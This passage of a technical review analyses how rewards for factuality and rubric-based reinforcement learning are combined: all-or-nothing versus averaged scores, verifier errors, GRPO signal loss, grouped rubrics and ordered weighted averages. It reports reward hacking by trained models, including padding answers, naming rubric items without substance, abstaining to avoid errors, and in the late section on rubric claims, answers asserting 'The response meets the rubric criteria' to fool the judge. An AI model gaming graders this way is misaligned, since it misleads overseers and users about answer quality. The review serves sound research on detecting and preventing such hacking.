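The paper gives two different starting points for long answers. The headline reduction of 39% is the fall from 61.9% to 37.5%, the averages of the first two rows, while the fall from 76.2% to 45.8% is for biographies alone. For short answers, the abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer" wrong answers are differences in percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% on PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame, and 43% on GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test.

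On long answers other than biographies, the binary and continuous rewards did about equally well. They differed more on short answers and in helpfulness. The continuous reward cut the AlpacaEval win rate by 23%, compared with 1.4% for Binary RAR. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained on the continuous reward tended to write more general and superficial text, much as models did under the precision rewards discussed earlier.

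Much of the gain on short answers came from abstention. The test prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, which the original Qwen3-8B rarely did. After training with Binary RAR, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It was also right more often when it did answer. On PopQA, accuracy on attempted questions was 40.2%, up from 22.3% before training, and on GPQA it was 60.9%, up from 49.4%.

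These figures imply that the model's caution reduced correct answers on PopQA from about 20.4% to 18.0% of all questions, while removing roughly 18 wrong answers for each correct one lost. On GPQA the ratio was about five to one. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so training had not removed the model's ability to produce the answers it withheld.

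### Why did the correct claims survive?

After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Cutting the same number of claims at random would have removed almost five correct ones. The model was evidently good at identifying doubtful claims.

The trained model still omitted less than the theory predicts. An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns a reward of 1, so no uncertain claim is worth making. Yet the model's biographies contained about five wrong claims each.

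The KL penalty explains part of the gap. With rewards of only 0 and 1, every passing answer gets the same boost at the exact optimum, so as $\beta$ becomes small the policy approaches

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,\ y \text{ passes})$$

This is the starting model with its failing answers filtered out. A long and a short answer that both pass keep their original odds relative to each other. Under an average, the odds of an answer that scores 0.95 relative to one that scores 0.90 rise by a factor of $e^{0.05/\beta}$, about 150 at $\beta = 0.01$. So even among good answers, the average keeps favouring small improvements in the score, including those from filler.

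Filtering still favours short answers, but within limits. Suppose the starting model writes five claims in 10% of its answers and thirty in the rest, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing. Short answers pass 77% of the time and long ones 21%, so filtering raises the share of short answers from 10% to 29%. If each claim passed only half the time, long answers would almost never pass, and nearly all the answers kept would be short. Detail therefore survives best on subjects where the starting model is already accurate.

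Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the penalty directly. With $\beta = 0.001$, the model wrote short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. With $\beta = 0.003$, neither happened. The formula can't explain this difference, since at both settings the exact optimum filters out nearly every failing answer. The stronger penalty must have helped by limiting how far the model drifted during a finite run. They also report using 0.001 for their main run on Qwen3-8B, whose win rate held up, so the ablation does not establish a safe value.

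Early stopping also protected helpfulness. The researchers stopped a run if a checkpoint fell by more than 10% on any of ten general tests, including AlpacaEval, so the small change in AlpacaEval win rate is partly a result of this rule. But the rule does not explain the advantage over the continuous reward, because the continuous-reward run was stopped after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 and still lost 23%.

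The verifier was also lenient. Its instructions treat extra information as correct unless the passages contradict it, and don't count omissions as errors. This makes a large difference under an all-or-nothing rule. In human checks, Song and colleagues found that 55% of claims were supported and under 3% were contradicted. At those rates, an answer with ten independent claims would pass a test for contradictions about 74% of the time, but would pass a test for full support only about once in 400 tries. A true but obscure detail could easily fail the support test but would rarely fail the contradiction test, which also lets through false details that no passage contradicts.

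In another run, a lenient reward measured the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, but helpfulness still fell as the model responded with true but less relevant statements. Helpfulness also fell with a yes/no reward that gave 1 to any answer with at least half of its claims supported. Of the versions the researchers tried, only the one that judged the whole answer and gave no partial credit avoided both problems.

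### Runs in which the answers shrank

In 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues combined an all-or-nothing reward with a stricter verifier, and their models did omit correct claims. They instructed the verifier to count a sentence as unsupported unless it could find a clear and indisputable excerpt, and they removed the KL penalty. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, Qwen3-4B's answers fell from 22.6 claims to 11.2. Multiplying by the share that were correct gives about 20.3 correct claims before training and 10.8 after, a loss of nearly half. This happened even though the reward subtracted up to 0.2 from answers with little information.

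The same model lost detail in biographies partly because it learned to refuse about 30% of the requests for them. The evaluation counted an answer without claims as fully correct, so the reported rise in error-free biographies, from 5% to 44%, includes many refusals.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 only if an answer contained no unsupported or contradicted sentences. Claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.4 to 8.6 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Scores for how well answers covered the points they ought to contain fell from 0.46 to 0.33 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.36 to 0.16 for the Llama model. In early runs on the Llama model, answers became shorter within a few training steps, and the final reward includes a fixed penalty for any answer too short to judge.

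These runs suggest that leniency and the KL penalty protected detail in Binary RAR, but they do not show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues' 2025 setup differed from Binary RAR in both respects and in its training questions. Their results also suggest that not every omission should be attributed to taking the minimum. When they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with the plain average, accuracy per claim improved slightly and little else changed.

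The favourable result has also been hard to repeat. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with Binary RAR and the continuous reward. They measured each method's average F1 over five sets of questions. F1 combines precision with the number of supported claims.

| Model | Before | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
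| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither is consistently ahead. On biographies alone, Binary RAR moved Qwen3-8B from 39.9 to 40.1. A model that dropped three quarters of its wrong claims and kept its correct ones, as in the original experiment, should have gained far more. This means that the most favourable evidence for an all-or-nothing reward comes largely from one group's runs. The new result does not refute the original, though, because Luo and colleagues used different training questions and had less reason to tune a baseline than its inventors did.

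### How verifier errors add up

A strict verifier makes omission worse partly because it rejects more true claims. Suppose it wrongly rejects a true claim with probability $a$, independently for each claim. An answer with $n$ true claims and no false ones then passes with probability $(1-a)^n$:

| Share of true claims rejected | 5 claims | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
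| 3% | 86% | 74% | 40% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

If the reward is the lowest claim score and the grader wrongly rejects 3% of correct claims, a flawless answer with five claims passes more than twice as often as one with thirty. Even a model that never made a mistake would therefore have a reason to make fewer claims. Averaging the scores removes that incentive, because the expected average is 0.97 at either length.

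Real error rates may be higher than any in the table. If VeriScore accepts 60% of claims, the accuracy Amatya and colleagues measured for its verdicts implies that it rejects about 20% of true claims. An answer with only five claims, all true, would then pass about a third of the time.

A short answer with an error can even pass more often than a long answer without one. Suppose the verifier rejects 3% of true claims and accepts 30% of false ones. An answer with four true claims and one false claim passes 27% of the time, while an answer with fifty true claims passes 22% of the time.

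These calculations assume that the verifier's errors are independent. If they cluster in a few answers, for example because a search returned pages about the wrong person, more answers pass overall. With an error rate of 3%, the pass rate for answers with thirty true claims could be anywhere from 10% to 97%.

The effect of verifier errors also depends on whether the verifier gives the same text the same verdict each time. If it does, its errors only remove some answers from the pool, and the odds of a flawless five-claim answer against a flawless thirty-claim one roughly double at the exact optimum. If the errors vary randomly from check to check, the short answer's expected reward is 0.46 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, that multiplies its odds by about 97, and a smaller $\beta$ would raise them far more. Random errors thus remove the protection that a yes/no reward gives to long answers that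 pass.

Binary RAR avoids some of this by having the verifier give one verdict on the whole answer instead of one per claim. A longer answer still gives the verifier more to misread, but a failed search no longer counts against a claim. Failed searches are probably the most common reason for rejecting true claims.

### When every sampled answer gets the same reward

Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, every advantage is zero if all the sampled answers fail, and the question teaches the model nothing. The minimum makes this likely for long answers. With a pass rate of $q$, a group of eight fails together with probability $(1-q)^8$:

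| Pass rate | All eight fail |
|---|---|
| 37% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

In Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, about 5% of Qwen3-4B's biographies and 1% of MiMo-7B's were free of error before training. At such rates, an all-or-nothing reward would give all eight answers in most groups the same score, so those groups would provide no training signal. The share of such groups is even larger if some questions are much harder than others. Averaging the per-claim scores would usually give the eight answers different rewards, since they rarely have exactly the same precision.

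The researchers used dynamic sampling, which discards groups of answers that all have the same reward and draws new ones. This saves computation but shifts training towards questions on which some answers already pass. In a group with one pass and seven failures, the passing answer has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failing answer has one of about −0.4. If the one answer passed because it was short, the update strongly reinforces brevity. Identical rewards also make preference pairs harder to build. Chen, Asai and colleagues did not build DPO data from Binary RAR, because on many questions the rewards gave no usable pair.

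In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) blame this loss of signal for a failed run. They trained a small model to check whether a source supports a claim and to explain its verdict with quoted evidence, reasoning steps and a diagnosis of any error. Training it on examples gave an F1 of 64.9. A further 350 steps of GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, did not improve the score. A reward that scored the format, evidence, reasoning, verdict and diagnosis separately and took their weighted sum raised F1 to 69.0.

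The numbers do not fit their explanation well. They report that advantages under the yes/no reward shrank to about ±0.05. By their formula, a group with two passes and six failures has advantages of about +1.7 for each pass and −0.6 for each failure. Their model passed about 37% of the time, and at that rate all eight outputs would fail in only one group in forty. Advantages could be tiny on average only if almost every group were all passes or all failures, with the model always right on some questions and always wrong on others. The richer reward may instead have helped by training the model to do things the verdict alone could not, such as writing in a readable format, which 28% of its outputs failed to do before GRPO.

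*SEVA* also provides only indirect evidence about the minimum, because its yes/no reward was based on a single verdict and did not combine the scores of several claims. It shows that a yes/no reward can fail to teach a model to write an answer with many parts, but does not establish why.

Learning also stops when every answer passes. *KARL* (2026) describes this for short factual questions, where a reward with fixed values for correct answers, abstentions and errors often led models to abstain on every question. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, so training could not lead the model back to answering.

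## What changes when the grader fixes the list of items?

When the grader writes the list of items in advance, the sum and the average of the scores differ only by a constant factor, and leaving out a listed item lowers the reward. Material that no item covers does not affect the reward. Training on a fixed list should therefore cause less omission but more padding than averaging over the model's own claims.

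The constant factor rarely matters in training either. GRPO's original form cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But in versions without this division, averaging the item scores instead of summing them keeps questions with long rubrics from dominating the update.

Padding can still raise the expected reward when unlisted material earns nothing, because the model doesn't see the rubric. Suppose a rubric has 25 equally weighted criteria, and one more sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion that the answer has missed. The sentence raises the expected average by 0.004 and cannot lower it, so the inclusion threshold is zero, as it was for the plain sum. Unlike under the plain sum, repeating a point earns nothing, and the reward stops rising once the answer meets every criterion.

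False claims also don't lower the score unless a criterion checks for them. One criterion in the Mary Anning rubric from the first section requires the answer to explain that the Geological Society did not admit her. An answer that wrongly calls her a fellow gets the same score as one that never mentions the society, because both miss this criterion.

### Negative criteria

A grader can discourage unwanted material by giving some criteria negative points. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote and that are worth between −10 and 10 points. The score for one answer is

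$$\frac{\text{points of all criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

An answer can therefore score below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the remaining steps, which average the scores over all conversations and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

A criterion with negative points can encourage a longer answer if it penalizes an omission. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces three criteria for a question about neck pain from leaning over a phone. Advice on posture and relieving the strain earns 9 points, and a suggestion to text less and call more earns 6. An answer loses 5 points if it does not say when to seek professional help. If these were the only criteria, an answer with only the advice on posture and strain would score (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27. Adding when to seek professional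 help would raise the score to 0.6.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different convention, giving credit for each fault an answer avoids. This doesn't change how answers to the same question rank, but it raised one untrained model's HealthBench score from 0.21 to 0.47. Scores under the two conventions are therefore not comparable.

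### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. Under explicit aggregation, a language model acting as judge gives a yes/no verdict $c_j$ on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Under implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and returns a single rating from 1 to 10.

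In one study, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, using a reference answer as a guide. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. Under explicit aggregation, an answer can fully make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting one important and one optional criterion, because their weights also add up to 1.0.

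Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and got the best overall results with implicit aggregation. They describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. When they removed the pitfall criteria, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain.

The two methods may differ in more than how they combine verdicts. The implicit judge is told to rate the "overall quality" of the response by how well it satisfies the rubric, so it may also mark an answer down for faults that no criterion mentions.

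### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested explicit aggregation against medical criteria not used in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, most with rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria, and measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that reflect physician consensus. These cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

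Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Average length grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Much of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for this case. A longer answer does not help meet either one. The first requires a referral that is urgent enough without being alarmist or so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second requires the model to find out what it needs to know to judge the urgency, or to give advice for each likely situation.

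The direction of the change is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both measures, and it agrees with physicians on the consensus criteria almost as well as the average physician does. When comparing whole answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. But a judge related to the one that provided the training reward measured a fall in appropriateness of only 8 points instead of 28.

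### Why grouping changes the incentive

If $p_i$ is the probability that an answer meets criterion $i$ and $W$ is the total weight, the expected reward under a weighted sum with positive weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Raising $p_i$ by 0.1 adds $0.1\, w_i / W$, whatever else the answer contains. With equal weights, a reminder to drink water counts as much as a correct decision to send the patient to hospital and is much easier to learn.

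Now suppose that the grader puts the criteria into groups, and a group earns its combined weight $W_k$ only if every criterion in it holds. Meeting criterion $i$ then changes the reward only when the rest of its group already holds. If the criteria are independent, the gain from raising $p_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{\substack{j \in k \\ j \neq i}} p_j$$

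The product is the probability that all the other criteria in the group are met. The table shows how much the expected reward increases when the model raises the probability of the water reminder from 0.5 to 1, with six equally weighted criteria in two groups of three.

| Rule | Gain from the reminder |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.083 |
| Grouped, the other two criteria each hold 20% of the time | 0.010 |
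| Grouped, the other two criteria each hold 90% of the time | 0.203 |

Each group follows the minimum rule, so it earns credit only if every item in it is satisfied. Grouping therefore gives little credit for an isolated easy item and a lot for the last missing one. In a group of $n$ equally weighted items, satisfying one is worth more than under the sum when the chance that the rest are satisfied is above $1/n$. But a short answer has no advantage, because leaving out a listed item fails the group.

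The researchers' method, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite the checklist as two to five groups before training. Each group has a short description ending with a failure clause, which lists conditions under which an answer fails that group, whatever else it contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model rewrote 32 criteria as four groups. One group, worth 59 of 233 points, covers recognising the emergency.

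That group also fails if the answer doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking, so an answer that correctly sends the patient to hospital but leaves this out would lose all 59 points. Grouping can make a minor omission lose as many points as a dangerous one, depending on which criteria the grader puts together.

### What the rewards favoured before training

The researchers also measured these incentives directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each reward changed, in points out of 100. "Grouped" means ProRubric's groups with the original wording of every criterion, and "holistic" means implicit aggregation.

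| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped | ProRubric | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a listed item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
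| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, simply naming an item raised the score eight times as much as deleting the key recommendation lowered it. Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, as expected from the algebra. It did not increase the penalty for deleting the key recommendation, perhaps because many of the groups had already failed for other reasons.

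No criterion ruled out the unnecessary test, so adding it made little difference to the score under the weighted sum or plain grouping. ProRubric penalised it through the failure clauses. The holistic judge also penalised it, which suggests that the judge applied standards that were not on the list.

### Which changes restored appropriateness?

The next step was to train the 4-billion-parameter model again with different rewards. Most results in the table are averages over three training runs.

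| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, holistic | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
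| Weighted sum, KL penalty $\beta = 0.01$ | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty $\beta = 0.04$ | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty $\beta = 0.01$ | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage. This is the clearest evidence that the aggregation rule itself matters. Holistic scoring recovered slightly more, but some of that gain may come from the judge applying standards that aren't on the list.

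How strictly each group is scored seems to matter less. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, about the same as the all-or-nothing version. A version that put all the criteria into a single group scored 36.9, though its coverage fell to 33.5.

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. Length alone is therefore an unlikely cause, although these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Every run in the table penalized answers over 4,096 tokens.

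The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and deducted points for unnecessary tests. They didn't help either. The easy criteria that kept their weight still earned credit whether or not the answer made the right decision. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) likewise treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices, since weights only rescale each criterion's contribution before the rule combines the contributions.

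With the weighted sum, a strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but the model kept only a third of its gain in coverage. The researchers conclude that the penalty works by stopping the model from learning. The penalty was more useful with ProRubric, where $\beta = 0.01$ preserved almost half of the gain in coverage and cut the loss of appropriateness by about two thirds.

Fine-tuning on the sample answers released with the training questions raised appropriateness to 66.3, the best result, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. This training used no rubric reward, but each sample answer had been chosen as the best of six by rubric score, so selecting answers with a rubric does not always cause the problem. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while ProRubric's score hardly changed.

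### Where grouping falls short

ProRubric still scored 17 points lower than the untrained model on appropriateness, and its answers were more than three times as long. One reason is that it adds up the group scores, so a strong result in one group can offset a failure in another. When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 80% of the decided pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in only 33%.

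Adding material can also raise the score even when each criterion requires real substance. In another set of edits, the researchers added correct, relevant material that no criterion covered. The weighted sum rose by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science, though in theory it should not have risen at all. Either the material met some criteria after all, or the judge gave it undeserved credit.

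The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. On a common set of appropriateness criteria, training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the original criteria worked in dialogue but recovered little in science, where ProRubric's rewritten descriptions recovered 7.5 points. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

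### Does the fault lie in the rubric or in the sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues earlier found a similar reversal and attributed it to what the rubrics left out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a weighted sum and a strong judge. A panel of three other models then compared the answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

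On a 1-to-7 scale, the panel's rating for completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The gap may be wider because the panel was instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

The researchers then sorted the criteria by type. Criteria that require something to be present made up 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the others than before.

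Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false stayed about the same. Padding would produce this pattern, since each added claim might be false. But Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and they never varied the rubric or the rule for combining scores.

One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports both this explanation and the alternative the paper presents. The researchers added a single criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness with and without that criterion.

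| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Holistic | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Under the weighted sum, the new criterion added 8.2 points, almost as many as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria. It also helped under the other two rewards, so most of its benefit adds to that of changing the aggregation. The 8.2 points somewhat overstate the benefit, because the new criterion rewards nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the test. The criterion was also a crude measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the training judge's "unmet" verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found about half of them unwarranted.

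The two explanations are compatible because they concern different steps. If two answers get the same verdict on every criterion, any rule that combines only those verdicts gives them the same reward, even if one contains an unlisted fault. Grouping can't penalise that fault, but it can reduce the incentive to add the material that introduces it. Results from Mahmoud and colleagues also fit the idea that a sum favours easy criteria. The share of safety disclaimers that the model supplied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while the share of specific factual statements rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

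Other researchers have tried to prevent these problems by changing the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. If the criteria have equal weights and the number removed is fixed, an answer's average reward over many random selections is the same as with the full rubric. Removing criteria at random may make a particular loophole harder to learn, but it adds no incentive to leave out padding.

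### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A judge can also give credit for content that isn't there. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, newly credited at each stage. All three models on the panel rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting one part of a two-part requirement or treating an implied statement as explicit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced such failures by deliberately building known biases into the judge.

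*OPD Before RL* documents an extreme case in science questions. A larger teacher model saw each rubric and wrote answers intended to score as high as possible. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on these answers, then trained it with a weighted sum of Qwen3-32B's verdicts on the rubric items. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the trained model wrote that it had presented the derivation, labelled each section and written at least 7,000 words. Its answer ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." Qwen3-32B gave the answer full marks, although the excerpt in the paper contains no derivation.

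After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's responses for claims of this kind. Wang and colleagues regraded the flagged responses with the same judge, telling it to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

They suspect that the teacher's answers already contained some of these claims and that the reward then reinforced them. A second model went through the same reinforcement learning, but it first learned from the word-by-word probabilities that the teacher assigned to the second model's own drafts. The search flagged only 1.7% of the second model's responses, and regrading barely changed its score.

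In another run, the teacher had no instruction to maximise the score, but a related failure still appeared. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, the model wrote an outline that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss the performance implications. The judge again gave the answer full marks. At that stage of training, regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

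Grouping the criteria would not solve this problem. A response that claims to have met every requirement can mislead the judge about a whole group at once, and the response then receives that group's full weight.

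## Do rules between the average and the minimum work better?

When the model writes its own claims, a rule between the average and the minimum still gives it an incentive to leave things out, because the highest-scoring answer is the single claim it is most sure of. Researchers have had more success with fixed lists of criteria, where a rule can single out some of them, for example by giving no credit until the essential ones are met. However, few of their experiments isolate the effect of the rule.

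### Weights for ranks

Ronald Yager introduced the ordered weighted average in 1988. For scores sorted from best to worst, $s_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(n)}$, and non-negative weights that add up to 1, it is

$$\text{OWA}(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_{(i)}$$

Yager also defined a measure called orness, which shows how close the rule comes to taking the maximum:

$$\text{orness} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (n-i)\, w_i$$

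The maximum has an orness of 1, the average 0.5 and the minimum 0. With four claims, weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 have an orness of 0.29. Under these weights, an answer with three supported claims out of four scores 9/16, or 0.56, compared with 0.75 under the average and 0 under the minimum.

Answers differ in length, so a reward needs a set of weights for every possible number of claims. Sha, Xu and Yin (2018), in *Elliptical Distributions-Based Weights-Determining Method for OWA Operators*, describe Yager's solution, which generates all of them from one function. This function, called a quantifier, never decreases and runs from $Q(0) = 0$ to $Q(1) = 1$. The weights are

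$$w_i = Q(i/n) - Q((i-1)/n)$$

For long lists, the orness approaches the area under $Q$.

| Quantifier | Weights for four claims, best to worst | Orness for long lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 below $r = 1$ (minimum) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| $r^2$ | 0.06, 0.19, 0.31, 0.44 | 1/3 |
| $r$ (average) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1/2 |
| $\sqrt{r}$ | 0.50, 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 | 2/3 |
| 1 above $r = 0$ (maximum) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

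If a program applies the weights for $r^2$ to scores sorted from worst to best, the orness becomes 2/3, and the rule falls between the average and the maximum instead of between the average and the minimum.

### Why yes/no scores leave only precision

Suppose the verifier supports $k$ of an answer's $n$ claims. The top $k$ scores are 1 and the rest are 0, so the OWA is the sum of the first $k$ weights:

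$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[\, Q(i/n) - Q((i-1)/n) \,\big] = Q(k/n)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, and $k/n$ is the answer's precision. If $Q$ rises throughout, the rule therefore ranks scored answers in the same order as precision does. If $Q$ has flat stretches, the rule produces ties but never reverses the order.

Changing $Q$ would thus have no effect on a method such as FactTune, which forms a preference pair from any two answers with unequal precision, because every increasing $Q$ gives the same preferred answer in each pair. Adding importance weights doesn't change this. Sha and colleagues describe a version that combines importance weights with rank weights. With yes/no scores, it returns $Q$ of the weighted share of items that hold, so on a rubric it ranks answers exactly as the weighted sum does.

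The result requires the same quantifier for all lengths. *A family of OWA operators based on Faulhaber's formulas* (Duarte and Téllez, 2018) instead calculates weights for each length from a chosen orness. With its default setting and an orness of 0.25, an answer with one supported claim out of three scores 0.069, while one with two out of seven scores 0.084. The longer answer scores higher despite its lower precision (29% versus 33%). A designer who fixes the orness this way may therefore reward length by accident.

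### What the weights do change

An answer's precision is uncertain until the verifier checks it, and $Q$ determines how much a good outcome makes up for a bad one. The table gives the expected rewards as the six Mary Anning claims are added in order from most to least likely to be true, assuming the claims are independent.

| Number of claims | Minimum | $r^2$ | Average | $\sqrt{r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
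| 1 | **0.950** | **0.950** | **0.950** | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.890 | 0.925 | **0.954** |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.883 | 0.934 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.694 | 0.813 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.564 | 0.730 | 0.847 |
| 6 | 0.033 | 0.438 | 0.642 | 0.794 |

With two claims, the verifier supports both 85.5% of the time and exactly one 14% of the time. Under $r^2$, an answer with one supported claim scores only 0.25, so the expected reward is $0.855 + 0.14 \times 0.25 = 0.89$. Under the square root, the same answer scores 0.71, so the expected reward is 0.954. The second claim then protects against scoring zero. Adding it raises the expected reward only if the probability that the verifier supports it is above 0.983 under $r^2$, 0.95 under the average and 0.887 under the square root.

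No rule between the average and the minimum can give a longer answer a higher expected reward than the safest claim alone. If $Q(r) \le r$ everywhere, the reward never exceeds the average score, so the expected reward is at most the average of the claims' probabilities. That average can't exceed the highest probability, which is the expected reward for making only the safest claim. This holds even if the claims aren't independent. A designer who wants to use rank weights to encourage more detail has to move from the average towards the maximum, and even the square root adds only one claim to the best answer here.

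The attitude to risk also matters less as answers get longer. If an answer has 40 independent claims, each with a 75% chance of being supported, its precision typically falls within about 7 points of 75%. $Q$ is nearly a straight line over that range, so the expected reward under $r^2$ is 0.567, close to the $0.75^2 = 0.5625$ for a precision of exactly 75%. The exception is when the claims are not independent, for example because the model has confused two people. If all 40 claims are supported 75% of the time and all unsupported otherwise, the expected reward under $r^2$ is 0.75.

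Supported filler still raises the score under any increasing $Q$. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim adds 0.006 under the average, 0.009 under $r^2$ and 0.004 under the square root. A rule partway between the average and the minimum, such as $r^2$, can therefore strengthen the incentive to pad relative to other terms in the reward, such as a bonus for relevance.

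Rules that rank answers in the same order can also produce different training updates. For the three Anning answers in the first section, the long answer's GRPO advantage is +0.27 under the average and +0.15 under $r^2$. Under $r^4$ it is −0.09, so training makes the long answer less likely even though it still ranks second.

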